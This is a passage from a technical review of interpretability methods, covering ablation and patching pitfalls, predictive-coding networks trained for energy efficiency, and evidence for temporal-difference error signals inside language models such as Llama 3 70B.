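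Zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same for a unit that carries signed errors, because a good predictor's signed errors average about zero. They differ for an error unit that can only be positive, because its average is positive. If that average is 2 and the gain is one half, mean ablation would push the estimate up by 1 at every step, even when every prediction was right.

### The running average under intervention

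For the numbers 4, 8 and 6, the error-correcting rule (which adds 1/t of the t-th error to its mean) and the sum-and-count rule both give running means of 4, 6 and 6.

If a researcher sets the second error to zero, the mean stays at 4 when the network reads 8. The third error is then 6 − 4 = 2, and adding a third of it brings the mean to 4.67. The network skips one update but keeps its earlier estimate, as expected under error correction. But the sum-and-count rule also gives 4 and 4.67 if the researcher replaces the 8 with a 4, because 8/2 = 4 and 14/3 = 4.67.

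| Change to the error-correcting rule | Averages reported | Change to the sum-and-count rule that gives the same averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 6 | None |
| Second error set to 0 | 4, 4, 4.67 | Input 8 replaced with 4 |
| Second error raised by 2 | 4, 7, 6.67 | Input 8 replaced with 10 |
| Second error lowered by 2 | 4, 5, 5.33 | Input 8 replaced with 6 |
| Stored mean raised by 3 before the last number | 4, 6, 8 | Stored sum raised by 6 |
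| Only the subtracted copy of the mean raised by 3 before the last number | 4, 6, 5 | No change to the stored sum |

The matches in the second, third and fourth rows are no accident, since

m + (x − m + d)/t = m + ((x + d) − m)/t

Adding d to the error has the same effect as adding d to the input, so a researcher who shifts a unit and gets exactly the predicted outputs may have found a unit that carries the input rather than the error. Changing the stored estimate doesn't distinguish the two rules either. With the mean raised from 6 to 9, the last input of 6 gives an error of −3 and a new mean of 8. In the other rule, a mean of 9 over two numbers corresponds to a sum of 18, and (18 + 6)/3 is also 8.

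What separates the rules is that the error-correcting rule uses its mean twice. One connection carries the mean forward to become the basis of the next mean, and another takes a copy of it to the subtraction. Before the last number, both carry 6. If the researcher raises only the copy to 9, the error becomes −3 but the stored mean is still 6, so the new mean is 5. Raising the stored mean therefore raises the output, while raising the copy lowers it. In the sum-and-count rule, the sum has no connection on which an increase would lower the average. (Replacing the last input with 3 would also give 5, but in this test the researcher leaves the input alone and changes a signal that comes from the stored mean.)

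Researchers therefore have to test connections as well as units. Rao and Ballard could do this in their model by cutting the feedback that carried the predictions. In a trained network, researchers would have to use path patching to show that the input raises the candidate error unit's activity, that the estimate lowers it, and that the unit's activity changes the estimate. They would also have to show that the input has no other route to the estimate. If it has one, the network may be averaging its inputs, with the error unit contributing little.

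A researcher can at least use an interchange intervention to distinguish an error unit from an input unit. Suppose that in another run the network receives 10 and then 8, so its second error is −2. If the researcher patches this error into the original run, the second mean becomes 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 6. Patching the input unit leaves the mean at 6, because the second number is 8 in both runs.

The distinction is harder to draw when the variables are directions spread over many units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a method called distributed alignment search, which learns where each variable lies. It trains an invertible map A that converts activations into new coordinates, patches the coordinates that a matrix D picks out, and converts the result back:

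ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D)A(h_target) + D A(h_source))

Training adjusts A until the patched network gives the outputs that the candidate algorithm predicts. The researchers then measure how often the outputs match those predictions on new patches.

Consider a network that holds the input x and the old mean m in two units and, at the second step, outputs their average. The map can describe the same state by the coordinates x − m and m. In the original run, both coordinates are 4. Replacing the first with its value from the other run, −2, gives a state with x = 2 and m = 4, and the network outputs 3. The network therefore passes the interchange test for an error variable, although it never subtracts anything. With non-linear maps the method can be much more misleading, and under some assumptions it can align any algorithm with a network.

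### Networks trained to save energy

*Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (Ali, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) examines whether predictive coding appears in a network that was not wired for it and was trained only to use less energy.

Each network saw ten images of handwritten digits in counting order, starting from a random digit and going from 9 back to 0. The images came from many writers, so the network could predict the next digit but not its exact shape. There were 784 units, one for each pixel. At each step, the network calculated

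p_t = W h_{t−1}

a_t = x_t + p_t

h_t = max(0, a_t)

Here x_t is the image, p_t is what each unit receives from the other units, and h_t is the units' output. The sum a_t is the preactivation. Training changed only the weights W between units, so a network could not save energy by learning to ignore the image. The loss was the average absolute preactivation, which Ali and colleagues used as a stand-in for the two largest uses of energy in the cortex, firing and sending signals between neurons. Lowering the loss pushes the outputs towards zero and, when the inputs are noisy, also keeps the weights small.

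In the ten trained networks, the signal p_t came to cancel the expected digit. The cancellation was blurred early in the sequence and became more precise as the network's place in the sequence became clearer.

The researchers then looked for separate prediction and error units. They reasoned that training would have driven a unit's preactivation to zero unless the unit did something useful, so they labelled a unit as a prediction unit if its preactivation at the last step was consistently away from zero for at least one digit, judged by a 99% interval around the median. To find error units, they replaced the second-to-last digit with one that broke the order, and labelled a unit as an error unit if its average response differed reliably from its response in normal sequences. Each network had, on average, 16.7 prediction units and 552 error units, including a few that met both definitions.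 The prediction units were mostly at the edges of the image, where the pixels are nearly always dark.

The criterion for error units is loose. A unit could meet it by responding to any kind of surprise, because the test doesn't measure whether the response has a sign or grows with the size of the error.

Ali and colleagues lesioned the networks by setting all the prediction units to zero while the network ran. An intact network used less and less energy as a sequence went on, but the lesioned networks improved only from the first image to the second. Their cancelling signal stayed close to the median of all the digit images, which is the best fixed prediction under a loss based on absolute values. Removing the same number of other units, chosen at random, had little effect. The result also held for sequences of colour photographs in a fixed order of categories, where the networks had 3,072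 units and an average of only 1.8 prediction units.

This is good evidence that a few units hold information about the place in the sequence and that the network depends on them to make specific predictions. It is weaker evidence about the role of the errors. The researchers didn't clamp or shift the error units. About 70% of all units were error units, so the random lesions must have removed mostly error units, with little effect. Silencing all the error units would be hard to interpret, because they also bring in the image. A more direct test would be to patch their outputs from a run with a surprising 7 into a normal run and check whether the network then starts cancelling an 8.

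### Whether error coding emerged or was implied by the loss

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and its unit receives −0.5 from the rest of the network. The preactivation is 0.3, which equals the error of a prediction of 0.5. The loss is therefore the average absolute prediction error, with the prediction's sign reversed. Ali and colleagues themselves note that replacing p_t with −p_t turns the objective into a prediction-error loss, and that in this setting there is "little to no difference" between minimising energy and predicting the input.

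They reply that predictive coding needs separate groups of units for predictions and errors as well as prediction itself, and that the loss does not require such groups. That is correct, but the architecture adds the network's feedback to the input in every unit, and the loss penalises whatever is left over. A network that does well on this loss therefore has to carry prediction errors in its pixel units, so the coding of errors did not emerge from a more general pressure to save energy.

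The comparison networks support the same conclusion. Ali and colleagues trained some networks to minimise only the units' outputs. These networks suppressed their units with strong, imprecise inhibition that did not improve during the sequence and required a large amount of signalling between units. Other networks had an added penalty on large weights, which the researchers tuned to bring energy use close to that of the main networks. These could reach similar energy use, but again through broad inhibition. So a network can save energy without making precise predictions, and the preactivation loss in particular produced those predictions.

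The architecture also partly settles whether errors drive the updates. An image reaches the other units only through h_t, which contains the part that the feedback failed to cancel, so anything the network learns from a new image must come from that remainder. The division of labour is the more interesting finding, since neither the loss nor the wiring required it. A plausible reason for it is that the network has to remember its place in the sequence, and units with dark pixels can hold that memory without constant disturbance from the images. When the researchers added units that received no pixels, the prediction units appeared there.

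### Eye movements and spiking neurons

Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, used the same kind of loss on a harder problem. Their network received seven patches of a photograph in an order that resembled human eye movements. Before each move to a new patch, it also received the direction and distance of the move. To predict the next patch, it had to combine this with information from the earlier patches.

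The trained network used less energy than several simpler predictors, including an identical network that received no information about the moves and a predictor that subtracted the previous patch. Although the network received only relative moves, a linear probe could recover the absolute position in the photograph from its hidden units (R² above 0.9). Nortmann and colleagues then silenced the 22 units (out of 4,096) with the largest weights in this probe. The correlation between the network's feedback and the ideal signal, the exact negative of the coming patch, dropped from 0.46 to 0.05. The feedback instead resembled the negative of the current patch (correlation 0.58), so the damaged network was in effect predicting that nothing would move.

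This is more informative than a drop in accuracy alone, because the lesion replaced one kind of prediction with another. It supports the claim that the network uses its code for position. That code is also more likely to have emerged, since the loss does not refer to position, and networks trained to recognise objects or to give stable responses within a scene did not develop it. But the subtraction comes from the loss, as it did in the digit networks.

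Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, built the comparison between signals from above and below into single neurons. Each model neuron has two compartments. The soma (cell body) receives signals from the layer below, and the apical tuft, a cluster of branches at the top of the cell, receives signals from the layer above. The network learned to classify handwritten digits, and one version also had to minimise an energy term, the absolute difference between the two compartments' voltages, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of signals.

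To test the feedback, the researchers clamped the output neurons to one digit and gave the network no image. In the version trained with the energy term, a decoder could turn the activity of the inner layers into a recognisable picture of that digit. When they covered half of a 3 and clamped the output to 3, the inner activity filled in the missing half. Neither result appeared in the version without the energy term. This is convincing evidence that the feedback carries predictions, though it comes from one network of each kind.

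Zhang and colleagues also showed complete images while clamping the output to the right digit or a wrong one. Neurons in the energy-trained network differed more in their responses to the two cases, which resembles an error response. But the tuft receives signals only from above, so clamping a different digit can change its voltage even if the neuron compares nothing. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have found error units. In their network, layers send each other predictions instead of errors, and the mismatch exists only as a difference between two voltages inside a cell. They contrast this with the digit networks of Ali and colleagues, where predictions act by inhibition within a layer. In Zhang and colleagues' network, predictions act by excitation from the layer above, because a matching signal minimises its loss. The two studies defined energy differently, and this led to different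 circuits.

### Controls that remove too little

Both lesion studies compared their chosen units with an equal number of random ones. Barez and colleagues recommend including this comparison in any test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. The comparison rules out the possibility that removing any 22 units would do the same damage, but it can be too easy to pass.

Nortmann and colleagues found that their 22 position units were significantly more active than the average hidden unit. They take this as a sign that the units are important, since the training discouraged activity. They may be right, but it also means that lesioning random units removed less activity than lesioning the position units. The digit networks probably have the same problem, because Ali and colleagues chose prediction units whose values were away from zero in a network that pushed its units towards zero.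 A fairer control would remove units with the same average output and equally strong outgoing connections.

Barez and colleagues describe further tests. A sufficiency test replaces the activity of everything outside the chosen components and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A specificity test checks whether the intervention also affects other behaviours. This matters for error units because a lesion that damages the network's access to its input will harm almost everything it does. Few explanations pass every test. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance. Ablations of reward-error features in Llama models, and of neurons that seem to carry values, need the same controls.

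### Activations that never occur in normal use

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. The network's behaviour may then depend on parts that normally have no effect. Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those produced by three common intervention methods and found that all three produced activations outside the natural distribution. They also note that some published experiments multiply a feature's activity by as much as 15.

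They give a small example of the harm this can do. A network has three hidden units, and a positive total output means class A. In normal use, the first or second unit is active for class A inputs, neither is active for class B inputs, and the third is never active. The researcher takes the average difference between the activations for the two classes and adds it to the activations for a class B input. The output becomes positive, as if the researcher had found the feature that makes an input an A. But for one of the two class B inputs in the example, the whole output comes from the third unit, so the intervention changed the answer through a pathway that the network does not use.

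The patch's effect can also stay hidden. In an extended version of the example, the patched network still answers A as long as a signal from the context is below 0.75. Above that, it switches to a third class, which it would do without the patch only if the signal reached 1. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this change.

Interventions on error signals almost always run into this problem, because in normal use the error always equals the input minus the prediction. Setting the second error to zero in the running average leaves an input of 8, a mean of 4 and an error of 0. Each value is ordinary, but the three never occur together in normal use. This is harmless in the simple rule, because only the error affects the next step. A trained network, however, might have other units that depend on both the input and the error. The researcher could avoid the conflict by patching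 all three values from another run, but that would also change the estimate, so the test would no longer isolate the error.

Researchers can at least measure how unusual a patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, records the mean and covariance of unpatched activations and flags any patched state whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean is above 2. This distance counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations, so it should flag the impossible combination in the running average. However, a threshold of 2 is too strict for components with many activations. If a component has 100 normally distributed activations, even an unpatched state is typically about 10 from the mean. A better threshold would be based on the distances of unpatched states.

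Grant and colleagues instead add a term to the training of the alignment map that keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small amount of this term brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On synthetic data, the distance between the patched and natural distributions was 0.032 for a map trained only to give the right outputs and 0.007 for one trained only to keep patched states close to natural ones. Both maps gave the right outputs more than 99% of the time. The researchers caution that closer states make activating an unused pathway less likely but still possible.

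### When other parts compensate

A network may use an error unit even if removing the unit has no effect on the output, because another part may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the separate parts that carry out attention. On a task that requires the name of the person who receives something, three heads are mainly responsible for copying the name to the output, and eight others serve as backups.

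*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how easily ablation reveals these backups. When the researchers removed one head at a time from the intact model, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen head outside the two groups only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). When they first removed the three main heads, the figure rose to 94%. Similarly, if two error units carry the same signal, removing either one alone might have no visible effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on this task increased self-repair after the loss of one head.

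In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether the other parts of a network really react when one part is removed. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied this signal along a scale λ instead of simply removing it. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between the two.

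On this scale, setting a signal to zero can be a much larger change than it seems. Suppose an error unit has a value of 4 on one input and 2 on its partner. The midpoint is 3, and each step of 1 in λ changes the value by 1. A value of 0 is then at λ = −3, far beyond the partner's value at λ = −1. If the partner's value were −4 instead, setting the unit to zero would put it exactly at the midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues therefore regard zero and mean ablations as doses of unknown size that vary from prompt to prompt.

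They then measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the verdict at each dose. Between λ = −1 and 1, the contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = own part + γλ

Of 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. For example, a direction that contributes 1 − 3λ works against the verdict by 2 in the intact model (λ = 1) and supports it by 1 when the signal is at its midpoint (λ = 0). Its slope stays the same and only the signal it opposes changes, but an ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that had switched on. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two new doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This is strong evidence against a sudden switch in this task, though the responses levelled off beyond λ = −1.

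Experiments on error signals should change the signal by several amounts in both directions and stay within the range of normal activations. But the straight lines also make one prediction of error correction weaker evidence for it. Many parts of these models respond in proportion to a change in an earlier signal, rising for one sign and falling for the other, on a task with no running estimate to correct. A proportional response therefore favours error correction only if its slope matches a gain that the researchers measured separately, for example from how far the network's predictions move after an unexpected input.

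## Reward prediction errors in language models

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Many of its algorithms use the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the difference between the value the learner expected from an action and the value the action turned out to have. Two groups of researchers have found signals in language models that resemble TD errors, but this resemblance does not by itself show that the models learn from the signals.

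### The TD error and the Q-value update

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward that a learner expects after taking action a in state s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. If the action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the TD error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum covers every action a′ that the learner could take next. Q-learning multiplies this error by a gain α and adds the result to the old value:

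Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Suppose a player who goes left reaches a room with an apple, where a second choice will earn points. The player's Q-value for going left is 2, and the better choice in the apple room has a Q-value of 6. Going left earns no points by itself, so with γ = 0.9 the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4. With α = 0.5, the Q-value for going left rises to 2 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 3.7. Some of the value of the second choice has passed back to the first before the player has received any points.

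Unlike a thermometer reading, the term 0.9 × 6 is itself an estimate. The update is otherwise ordinary error correction, so a network could again reach 3.7 by taking a weighted average (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5.4), without representing δ.

### Llama on a two-step task

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal difference (TD) errors in Llama 3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights. In their two-step task, the first choice (left or right) leads to an apple or an orange and earns no points. The second choice (again left or right) earns points that depend on the path. The prompt recorded every earlier episode. Llama's weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by using that record.

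Llama played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs. Choices in the first seven episodes were random so that the record would cover more of the options. Llama often found the best path, but a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

The researchers then fitted three models to Llama's choices. One was Q-learning, and another was a myopic version with γ set to 0, in which the value of the second choice does not affect the value of the first. (In the apple example, the myopic model's error would be 0 − 2 = −2, and the value of going left would fall towards zero.) The third model predicted that Llama would repeat whatever it had often done in the same state. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log p over the choices, where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice Llama made, so lower scores are better. Q-learning scored 2729, the myopic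 model 2864 and the repetition model 5745.

Q-learning's advantage over the myopic model is statistically reliable (p = 0.001 in a paired test across runs) but small. There were 6,000 choices, or 4,600 without the random episodes, so a difference of 135 means that Q-learning gave Llama's choices a probability only about 2–3% higher on average. The repetition score is even less informative. It is worse than guessing, but a model with an adjustable tendency to repeat would do no worse than guessing, because that tendency could be set to zero. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency to the Q-learning model.

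None of the three models plans. A planner would store the reward from each second choice and use those rewards to work out the best path, without storing a value for the first choice. A planner and a Q-learner end up making the same choices while the rewards stay the same, but they can differ after the rewards change. Suppose going left to the apple room and then right has been giving 9 points, the other choice in the apple room gives 5, and the best choice in the orange room gives 6. If the best path suddenly gives 0, a planner needs only one bad episode to switch to the orange room. A Q-learner with a gain of 0.1, the value the researchers used, lowers its estimate from 9 to 8.1 and goes left again. The researchers ran a version of the task in which the rewards changed partway through, but did not compare Llama's choices with a planner's.

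A reviewer suggested testing a simple memory model, in which Llama looks up the episode with the highest reward and tends to repeat what it did there. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices in the two-step task better than this look-up model did.

### The feature in layer 34

To find a signal for the errors, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each of Llama's 80 layers. The training data included versions of the task in which the rewards, or the fruit each choice led to, changed partway through, because such changes produce large TD errors. They calculated the Q-learning model's errors and correlated them with every feature. The best match was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activity jumped when a reward or a fruit was unexpected.

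A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation (0.58² ≈ 0.34), and two choices probably inflate it. The researchers picked the best feature from many candidates, and they averaged the TD error over the last four transitions, partly because this gave a good fit to Llama's activations. The feature could also reflect only the outcome, like the signals that Stenner and colleagues recorded from patients as they gambled.

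When the researchers set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned fewer points and Q-learning fitted its choices less well. When they multiplied the feature by −10, features in later layers correlated less strongly with Q-values and TD errors.

As a control, the researchers switched off the feature in layer 34 that had the lowest correlation with the TD error, and Llama's choices fitted Q-learning no worse than before. Both conditions replaced Llama's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, so the reconstruction alone can't explain the damage. But the control doesn't show that the damage comes from losing an error signal. The least correlated feature may hardly ever be active, and removing it would then be harmless whether or not the other feature carried an error signal. A better control would be a feature that is as active and affects the output as much,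 but carries something else the task requires, such as which fruit Llama has just seen.

Zero is also not a neutral value here, because features of this kind of autoencoder can't be negative. If this one represents positive errors by rising above a resting level and negative errors by falling below it, setting it to zero signals a large negative error before every choice.

The timing of the ablation matters more than either of these. The researchers removed the feature at the word just before each choice, so the result shows that the choice depends on the feature at that moment, but not that the feature had changed a Q-value for later use. Removing a feature that meant "this option looks good" would impair the choices in the same way.

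### A grid and a graph

In the second task, Llama read the moves of a Q-learning program searching a 5 × 5 grid for a fixed goal and predicted the next one, rather than making the moves itself. The program received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Llama's predictions improved as it read more moves. They were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so Llama was using the rewards.

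It is less clear how Llama predicted the program's moves. The prompt gave the program's coordinates at every step, so a network could predict moves towards the square where the +1 had appeared, without computing any Q-values. One control provides some evidence that Llama did something like this. When the researchers swapped the signs, so that reaching the goal gave −1 and every other step gave +1, the predictions worsened less than when they removed the rewards altogether. A Q-learner with these rewards would learn to avoid the goal, but a network that used the one differing reward to locate the goal would hardly be affected. This evidence is weak, because Llama could also have inferred from the moves themselves where the program was heading.

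In most layers, the best features correlated more strongly with the TD errors of the program that made the moves than with those of a learner trained on random rewards. Switching off four features from layer 40 onwards, each with a correlation of at least 0.75, made Llama's predictions much worse, whereas switching off the least correlated features in the same layers had very little effect.

The correlations are higher than on the two-step task, but they were also easier to obtain. If the Q-values start near zero, the errors start near −1 and shrink as the program learns, so a feature that reflects only how much of the record Llama has read will correlate with them. The researchers also averaged the errors over the whole history, which makes them smoother, and slowly changing signals are more likely to correlate by chance.

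The look-up model predicted the moves on the small grid about as well as Llama did, because the Q-learning program's path became nearly the same in every episode. To tell the two apart, Demircan and colleagues used a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting square in each episode. The look-up model stayed near chance, while Llama kept improving. In squares that the program had previously reached only from other starting points, Llama's probabilities matched the program's. The researchers conclude that Llama is "indeed doing TD learning". The test rules out replaying the single best episode, but a network that headed for the goal's coordinates or a planner with a map of the grid would also cope with new starting squares.

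The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk around a graph of 15 nodes, each labelled with a common word, and predicted the next word. The graph had three communities of five nodes, with a few links between communities. Every node had four neighbours, so no predictor could be right more than 25% of the time on average. Llama reached 24.3% accuracy.

TD learning can apply here too, if the learner predicts visits instead of rewards. Let M(s) be a list of the discounted number of future visits to each node, starting from node s. This list is called the successor representation, and its TD error is

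δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′) − M(s)

where 1ₛ counts the present visit to s and s′ is the next node. Llama's features correlated with the successor representation at up to 0.62, against 0.49 for a table of transition probabilities that a learner could build by counting. They correlated with the TD errors at up to 0.60, against 0.18 for a measure of surprise based on that table.

This is good evidence that Llama represents which nodes lie near each other over several steps. It is much weaker evidence about how Llama learned this, because a network can calculate the successor representation directly from the transition table T:

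M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

Here I is the term for the present visit, γT the term for visits one step ahead, and so on. An even simpler method is to take a fading average of the words that came before each node. This average would settle on the same pattern, because a random walk on this graph looks the same backwards as forwards. Attention is well suited to computing such averages, and they don't require a TD error.

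Switching off the feature that best matched the TD error, in layer 64, lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and disrupted the community structure in the next layer. Features that tracked the TD error soon reappeared in later layers, but the correlation with the successor representation stayed lower, which is some evidence against the idea that one produces the other.

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses with two other language models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The grid and graph results were similar. On the two-step task, both models played worse than Llama, and the reinforcement-learning models predicted their choices less accurately. Even so, the correlations between features and TD errors were about as strong as in Llama. This makes it less likely that the correlations are specific to Llama. It also suggests that a language model can carry a signal resembling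 a TD error without learning the task well from it.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied language models solving problems, mostly in mathematics. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in the residual stream. "Value neurons" are those that best predict the value, and "dopamine neurons" are those that best predict how the value changes from one paragraph to the next.

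To find the value neurons, the researchers trained a probe on all the activations in a layer, then kept only the inputs with the largest weights. With just 1% of its inputs, the probe could predict moderately well whether the model's answer would be right, before the model had written anything. Across four models and two sets of questions, with the best degree of pruning, the probe scored a correctly answered question higher than a wrongly answered one in 67% of pairs. Question length alone achieved 62%, so the probe's scores may partly reflect how hard a question looks.

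A separate program trained the probe by temporal-difference (TD) learning. It calculated the TD errors and changed only the probe's weights, so the probe's training is not evidence that the language model itself learns this way.

For the dopamine neurons, the researchers stopped the model after each paragraph, let it finish the answer several times, and counted how often it succeeded. Because there is no reward until the end and the discount factor is almost exactly 1, the TD error for a paragraph is roughly the change in success rate. If 3 in 10 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 8 in 10 after it, the error is about 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs with an error above 0.3 or below −0.3.

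In a model with 7 billion weights, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the errors averaged 0.281 across layers. This weak correlation fell to 0.152 when the researchers included errors as small as 0.1. The probe seems to separate major progress from serious mistakes better than it ranks smaller changes. The results also call for caution because the researchers rescaled each neuron's activity by its mean and spread over the whole answer, so the probe's input for one paragraph depended partly on later text.

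The signal can still be used to improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates for each next step and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random. But an outside program read the signal and acted on it, so the improvement doesn't show that the models use it themselves.

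### What the ablations removed

Xu and colleagues then ablated 1% of the neurons in a single layer by setting them to zero, and measured accuracy on MATH500. The model was a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen that its developers had further trained with reinforcement learning. It scored 75.2% without ablation. The table gives its accuracy after ablation, in per cent. Wanda is a method that uses both weights and activations to decide which parts of a network to prune.

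| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons with the largest weights | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

Removing the value neurons has very large effects, while removing an arbitrary 1% of a layer does not. Removing neurons selected in the same way from a probe trained to predict the next token also made no difference. The value neurons therefore clearly matter to the model, but these results don't establish whether they matter because they carry value.

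The researchers call this evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. One is that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons. A comparison elsewhere in the paper gives some idea of how stable the selection is. The top 1% of value neurons in two models fine-tuned from the same base model overlapped by about 38%, far more than the 1% expected by chance but still less than half.

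The other confound is that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, where setting a value to zero is a bigger change. In layer 2, the researchers compared the value neurons with four groups of neurons known for large or unusual effects. Removing any of these groups did less damage than removing the value neurons, with the lowest accuracy at 65.8%. This makes the confound less likely in layer 2, but they did not repeat the comparison in layer 5, where removing the value neurons reduced accuracy to 1.2%. A model that had lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should still solve some problems, so a drop to nearly zero looks more like general damage.

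Xu and colleagues also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed by less than 4 percentage points. But factual answers are short and worked solutions are long. Suppose the ablation ruins 1 token in 500. An answer of 5 tokens would then survive 99% of the time, and one of 500 tokens only 37% of the time. A long task that needs little reasoning, such as copying out a passage, would be a fairer comparison. (The researchers thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but do not report its results.)

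These ablations removed value neurons, not dopamine neurons. Only one experiment linked the two. It removed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers and recorded a dopamine neuron in layer 5. The peaks and troughs in that neuron's activity moved, whereas removing a random 20% of neurons left them largely in place. This is consistent with the model computing the change in value from the value. TD learning also requires the error to affect a value, which the experiment did not test.

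### Following an error without learning from it

In the work of Xu and colleagues, the TD error is the change in the estimated chance of success as the text grows. This estimate can change even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a half-finished answer has a 50% chance of success, and the next paragraph is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%. The TD error will be 0.3 or −0.3, although the original estimate of 50% was correct. Similarly, a chess program's estimate of who will win jumps after a blunder, but the program doesn't go back and re-evaluate the position before it.

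The model would also gain little from correcting the earlier estimate. In the two-step task, the same first choice comes up in every episode, so a better value for it improves later choices. A half-finished answer to a mathematics problem occurs only once. The model may still benefit from noticing the change, for example by going back to check a suspicious step, but it would then be using the signal to decide what to do next rather than to learn a value.

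The dopamine neurons might also carry something simpler than an error, such as a signal of whether things are going well. *How's it going reinforcement learning in language models*, a summary of work at New York University with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, reports a signal of roughly this kind. The researchers trained language models on mazes made of emoji, with rewards for one kind of tile and punishments for another. They compared the models' activations on moves to the two kinds of tile and extracted a direction for each. The reward direction was more active when a model answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence. Adding these directions to the activations of a model that had never trained on the maze changed its sentiment, its confidence and how often it backtracked. The summary presents the directions as an axis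 for how well things are going relative to the model's goals, but doesn't claim that the signal subtracts an expectation, as a prediction error would.

A signal for "going well" would also peak at a breakthrough and dip at a mistake. But when the model takes a good step that was expected, this signal should stay high, while a TD error would be close to zero. Xu and colleagues kept only errors larger than 0.3, which excluded most of the steps that could distinguish the two. In one of their plotted examples, the neuron's activity dropped during a stretch of correct, predictable reasoning, which is evidence for a TD error. Measuring this across all the expected steps would give far stronger evidence than a single example.

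### A test for TD learning

Some systems are designed to learn from the TD error. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (Guan, Verch and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called Artificial Dopamine, built to study how dopamine might guide learning in the brain. Each layer predicts Q-values, calculates its own TD error, and uses that error to change its own weights, so the system would stop learning if the errors were held at zero. On 14 tasks, it often did about as well as networks that pass errors backwards from layer to layer.

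A language model with fixed weights would have to do the same in its activations. This seems possible, because simplified transformers trained specifically on reinforcement-learning problems learned TD methods in a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which Demircan and colleagues cite. But to show that Llama does it, researchers would have to find that the error later changes the value of the earlier state in the right direction.

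In the apple example, the player's error after going left is 3.4, and the Q-value for going left rises from 2 to 3.7. Researchers could change the candidate error signal by 2 at the point in the text where the apple appears, then wait for the next episode:

| Error signal after reaching the apple | Q-value for going left in the next episode |
|---|---|
| Unchanged at 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Raised to 5.4 | 4.7 |
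| Lowered to 1.4 | 2.7 |

Llama should then become more likely to go left after the increase and less likely after the decrease. The values of going right and of the two choices in the apple room should not change directly. If only the choice that immediately follows the intervention changes, the signal guides behaviour but is not used for learning.

The researchers would also need to avoid intervening on the activations at the later choice. A language model like Llama doesn't revise its activations at earlier positions, so a new Q-value has to appear at a later position, and the error can influence it only through attention. Demircan and colleagues suggest using path patching to look for such circuits.

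As with the running average, even this result could come from a unit that carries the outcome. Researchers would therefore also have to raise the copy of the old Q-value used in the subtraction, while leaving any other copies unchanged. Raising it from 2 to 4 would reduce the error to 1.4 and the new Q-value to 2.7.

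## Networks built to compute prediction errors

Researchers can check a test for error correction by first trying it on networks whose algorithm they know from the design. A good test should distinguish networks built to correct errors from those built without error correction. Trying the test on Llama alone can't show whether it works, because nobody knows in advance whether Llama corrects errors.

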